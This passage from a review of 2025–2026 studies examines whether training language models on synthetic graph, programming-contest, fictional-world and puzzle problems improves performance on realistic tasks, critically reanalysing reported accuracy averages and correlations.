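Largely the same team tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the model doesn't have to copy anyone's wording. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the training problems were to determine whether two nodes are connected and to find the shortest path between them. One scoring rule used only the final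 answer. Another also covered the steps and deducted points for invented links.

On new problems of the same kind as the training problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 23.2% before training, 73.8% after training to imitate solutions, and 93.2% after reward-based training with checked steps and no imitation.

The eight real-world tests were the four from NLGift, two tests of factual knowledge and two on Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle. On five of them, at least one version trained with these methods did significantly better than the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 12.9% over their baselines.

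The study's average improvements are hard to interpret because they are averages of percentage changes in accuracy. One version of Llama has the highest average increase, 36.7%, even though its average accuracy over the eight tests fell from 45.3% to 43.6%. Its accuracy on Blocksworld planning rose from 7.4% to 26.2%, which counts as a 254% increase and outweighs a fall from 50.8% to 31.3% on Knowledge Crosswords.

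By that ordinary average, only three of the 14 trained versions beat the model they started from, and the largest gain was 1.4 points. None of the three was trained by imitation. The ten versions that began with imitation all did worse than the starting model, whether or not they were trained further. Reward-based training seems to have avoided most of the damage from imitation but added little. Among individual tasks, the largest gains were on Blocksworld, a formal puzzle with stated rules and hardly a real-world task.

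The study also reports a correlation of −0.336 between accuracy on the synthetic problems and average accuracy on the real-world ones. This is consistent with the improvement on five of the eight tests, because a test counts as improved if any version of a model did better on it. The correlation is calculated across model versions, using each version's average over all eight tests, so losses on some tests can cancel gains on others. For example, after imitation, Llama's synthetic accuracy was 50.6 points higher and its Blocksworld planning score rose from 7.4% to 20.2%, but its real-world average fell from 45.3% to 40.5%.

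The negative correlation is weak evidence of harm. If it covers the 16 versions with real-world results, including the two untrained models, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 20% of the time even with no true relation. But we see no sign of the strong positive correlation we would expect if synthetic accuracy measured a skill that these tests require.

Training on real examples first didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 6,000 real-world examples, then used reinforcement learning on synthetic problems. The second stage raised six of 18 scores, none significantly.

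### Broader gains from much more data

*Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a different group, reports more success with a training set called GraphPile. It covers 23 graph tasks and contains step-by-step solutions, programs, records of programs running, and graphs whose numbered nodes GPT-4o renamed after real things.

| | NLGift | Reward-based follow-up | GraphPile |
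|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500 to 1,000 worked solutions | About 1,000 problems with automatic scoring | 2.7 million examples (10.9 billion tokens) |
| Models | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Main comparison | The model before training, and after training on the target task | The model before training, and after imitation | The model before training |
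| Target tasks | Everyday knowledge and planning | The same, plus facts and Blocksworld | Mathematics, logic, code, common sense, questions that combine facts |

Average accuracy on eleven mathematics tests rose by 2.8 to 4.9 points. On eleven other tests, Llama 3.1's average rose from 28.6% to 45.1%. Two of those are graph tests. On the other nine, which don't mention graphs, the average still rose substantially, from about 31% to 41%.

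The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference from NLGift. Trained on a fifth of GraphPile, which is still about half a million examples, Gemma hardly improved on anything except graph problems.

There was no control model trained on 10.9 billion tokens of other step-by-step text, so we can't tell whether graphs mattered or whether any large set of worked solutions would have done as well. Some of the gains also seem to come from better formatting. RuleTaker consists of true-or-false questions, and Gemma's score on it rose from 3.4% to 20.5%. Guessing would get about half of them right, so before this training the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer.

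Another experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers trained both the original models and the GraphPile versions on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, which should have taught both how to present an answer. Gemma then scored 61.0% with GraphPile and 37.4% without it, and Llama 3 scored 77.1% with it and 67.4% without. The difference for Llama 3.1 was only 1.3 points. Formatting probably doesn't explain the two larger differences.

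The graphs with realistic names contributed little. When the researchers left them out, Gemma's averages in mathematics, logic and code changed by less than half a point, and only common sense fell noticeably, from 45.0% to 43.1%. Leaving out the records of running programs cut Gemma's code score from 19.9% to 9.7%. Training on synthetic problems also worsened performance on some tasks. Llama 3 lost 7.3 points on mathematics problems that come with tables, and Zhang and colleagues mention declines in translation and summarising.

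### Programming problems rewritten as exam questions

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) goes much further than renaming nodes. It rewrites about 10,000 programming-contest problems to read like exam questions. In its method, MIMIC, a language model reduces each problem to its mathematical content and builds that into a passage from an educational text. A program known to be correct then runs on chosen inputs and prints its intermediate values, which a model turns into a worked solution.

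They suspected that the usual contest wording makes models recall program templates instead of working through the case in front of them. To check, they gave a Qwen3 model problems in several formats and counted how often it tried to write code while reasoning. (The text gives the model's size as 32 billion parameters and a table caption as 8 billion.)

| Format | Accuracy | Attempts with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
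|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contest wording | 23.8% | 38.7% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Contest story removed | 34.4% | 29.9% | 30.6% | 36.0% |
| Rewritten as an exam question | 42.2% | 0.7% | 15.0% | 42.4% |

In a fourth format, a model wrote the final question freely. Accuracy was 61.8%, but the questions had become too easy for a fair comparison.

The exam wording almost eliminated attempts at code, which fits the suspicion about templates, but those attempts explain little of the difference in accuracy. If the model had never written code for the original problems and had answered 27.2% of them correctly, its accuracy would have risen by only 3.4 points. The other 15 points come from better answers among attempts without code. The exam questions may simply be easier to read, and more than half of the total rise came from deleting the contest story, before anyone added a realistic setting.

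The training results are better evidence for realistic wording, because one comparison used the same contest problems and test cases in their original wording. These are average scores for Qwen3-4B after reward-based training. The general average excludes MIMIC's own test, which the published average includes.

| Training data | General reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 64.2 |
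| MIMIC | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Contest problems, original wording | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| SynLogic (generated logic problems) | 59.4 | 66.0 |
| Enigmata (generated puzzles) | 59.7 | 65.2 |

The paper also compares MIMIC with two other methods, CoE and TeaR, but their scores are identical to those for the contest problems in their original wording, so they add no separate evidence.

The wording mattered even more when the model was trained by imitation. Training on the original contest problems lowered its mathematics average from 64.2% to 43.4%, while training on MIMIC's problems raised it slightly, to 65.0%. So imitation doesn't always hurt performance as it did with graph problems.

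Some of these averages depend heavily on single tests. About two thirds of MIMIC's gain in mathematics comes from the AIME, which has few questions. More than half of its lead over the original wording in general reasoning comes from DROP, a test that asks for counts and sums based on a written passage. We would expect practice with stories to help on DROP, since the model has to find the quantities in the text before it can calculate. Realistic wording in training may therefore improve the recovery step in particular. The study has no test that resembles a receptionist's notes, so we don't know how far the benefit extends to descriptions people write at work.

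### Fictional worlds and puzzles

The clearest cases of transfer from generated problems to realistic text date from 2026 and involve questions that require a model to follow a chain of facts. A program generates a set of fictional people, a short article about each from templates, and questions such as who the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend is. To answer, the model has to follow links in a graph, where the links are sentences in different articles.

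In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on generated problems about invented people, with all the articles in the prompt and a reward for correct answers. The models improved on all five tests of questions about real-world topics, although the training problems contained no facts that were useful there. Training models to imitate worked solutions to the same kind of problem improved performance only on the generated problems. The graph studies found the same contrast between imitation and reward, but much weaker transfer. The target tasks may explain the difference, because in these tests the prompt contains the facts the model needs.

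In *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), the model had to search for the articles itself. After training on about 55,000 generated questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, rose from 44.2 to 64.1. On FRAMES, which requires longer chains, it rose from 16.2 to 35.4. (The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100.)

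Part of this gain could come from learning to use the search commands, but that can't explain why different types of training question had different effects when the researchers kept the commands the same. Questions that followed longer chains produced most of the transfer. Questions that added conditions, such as a person's hobby, made transfer worse, because the models learned to find the right article with a single search for a rare detail and stopped breaking questions into steps.

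SynthWorlds is a pair of tests with the same questions, one about real things and the other about invented counterparts. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.6 on the real version and 15.6 on the invented one, presumably because it had already learned some of the real facts. After training in fictional worlds, it scored 39.1 on the real version and 40.6 on the invented one. The gap also closed for a smaller Qwen model, but not for Llama 3.2 3B or Phi-4-mini.

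Training on real questions worked better than training on the same number of synthetic ones for older Wikipedia tests, which are similar to the tests the real questions came from. On newer tests, this advantage shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models.

Training on puzzles can help with mathematics too. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained only on constraint puzzles after pretraining. With this training, it solved more hard mathematics problems when it had several attempts at each. More varied attempts could produce this result even if the model didn't become more reliable on a single try.

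A model can also learn a skill in training and then often fail to use it on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to run functions backwards. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, an output of 31 could come from 31, 36, 81 or 86, and the model has to find several such inputs. On new functions with short outputs, it was right about 90% of the time and worked backwards through the function in 85% of its answers. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole inputs one after another, often until it ran out of tokens. When inputs and outputs had different lengths, its accuracy was 6%.

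Adding training problems with only one possible answer nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder sets, and its accuracy rose considerably. The added problems resembled the harder sets less than the original training problems did. Pang and Wang think the added problems helped because each step is less uncertain, so working backwards succeeds more reliably during training. Training may therefore fail to transfer because of the choice of problems, even when the two tasks share a skill.
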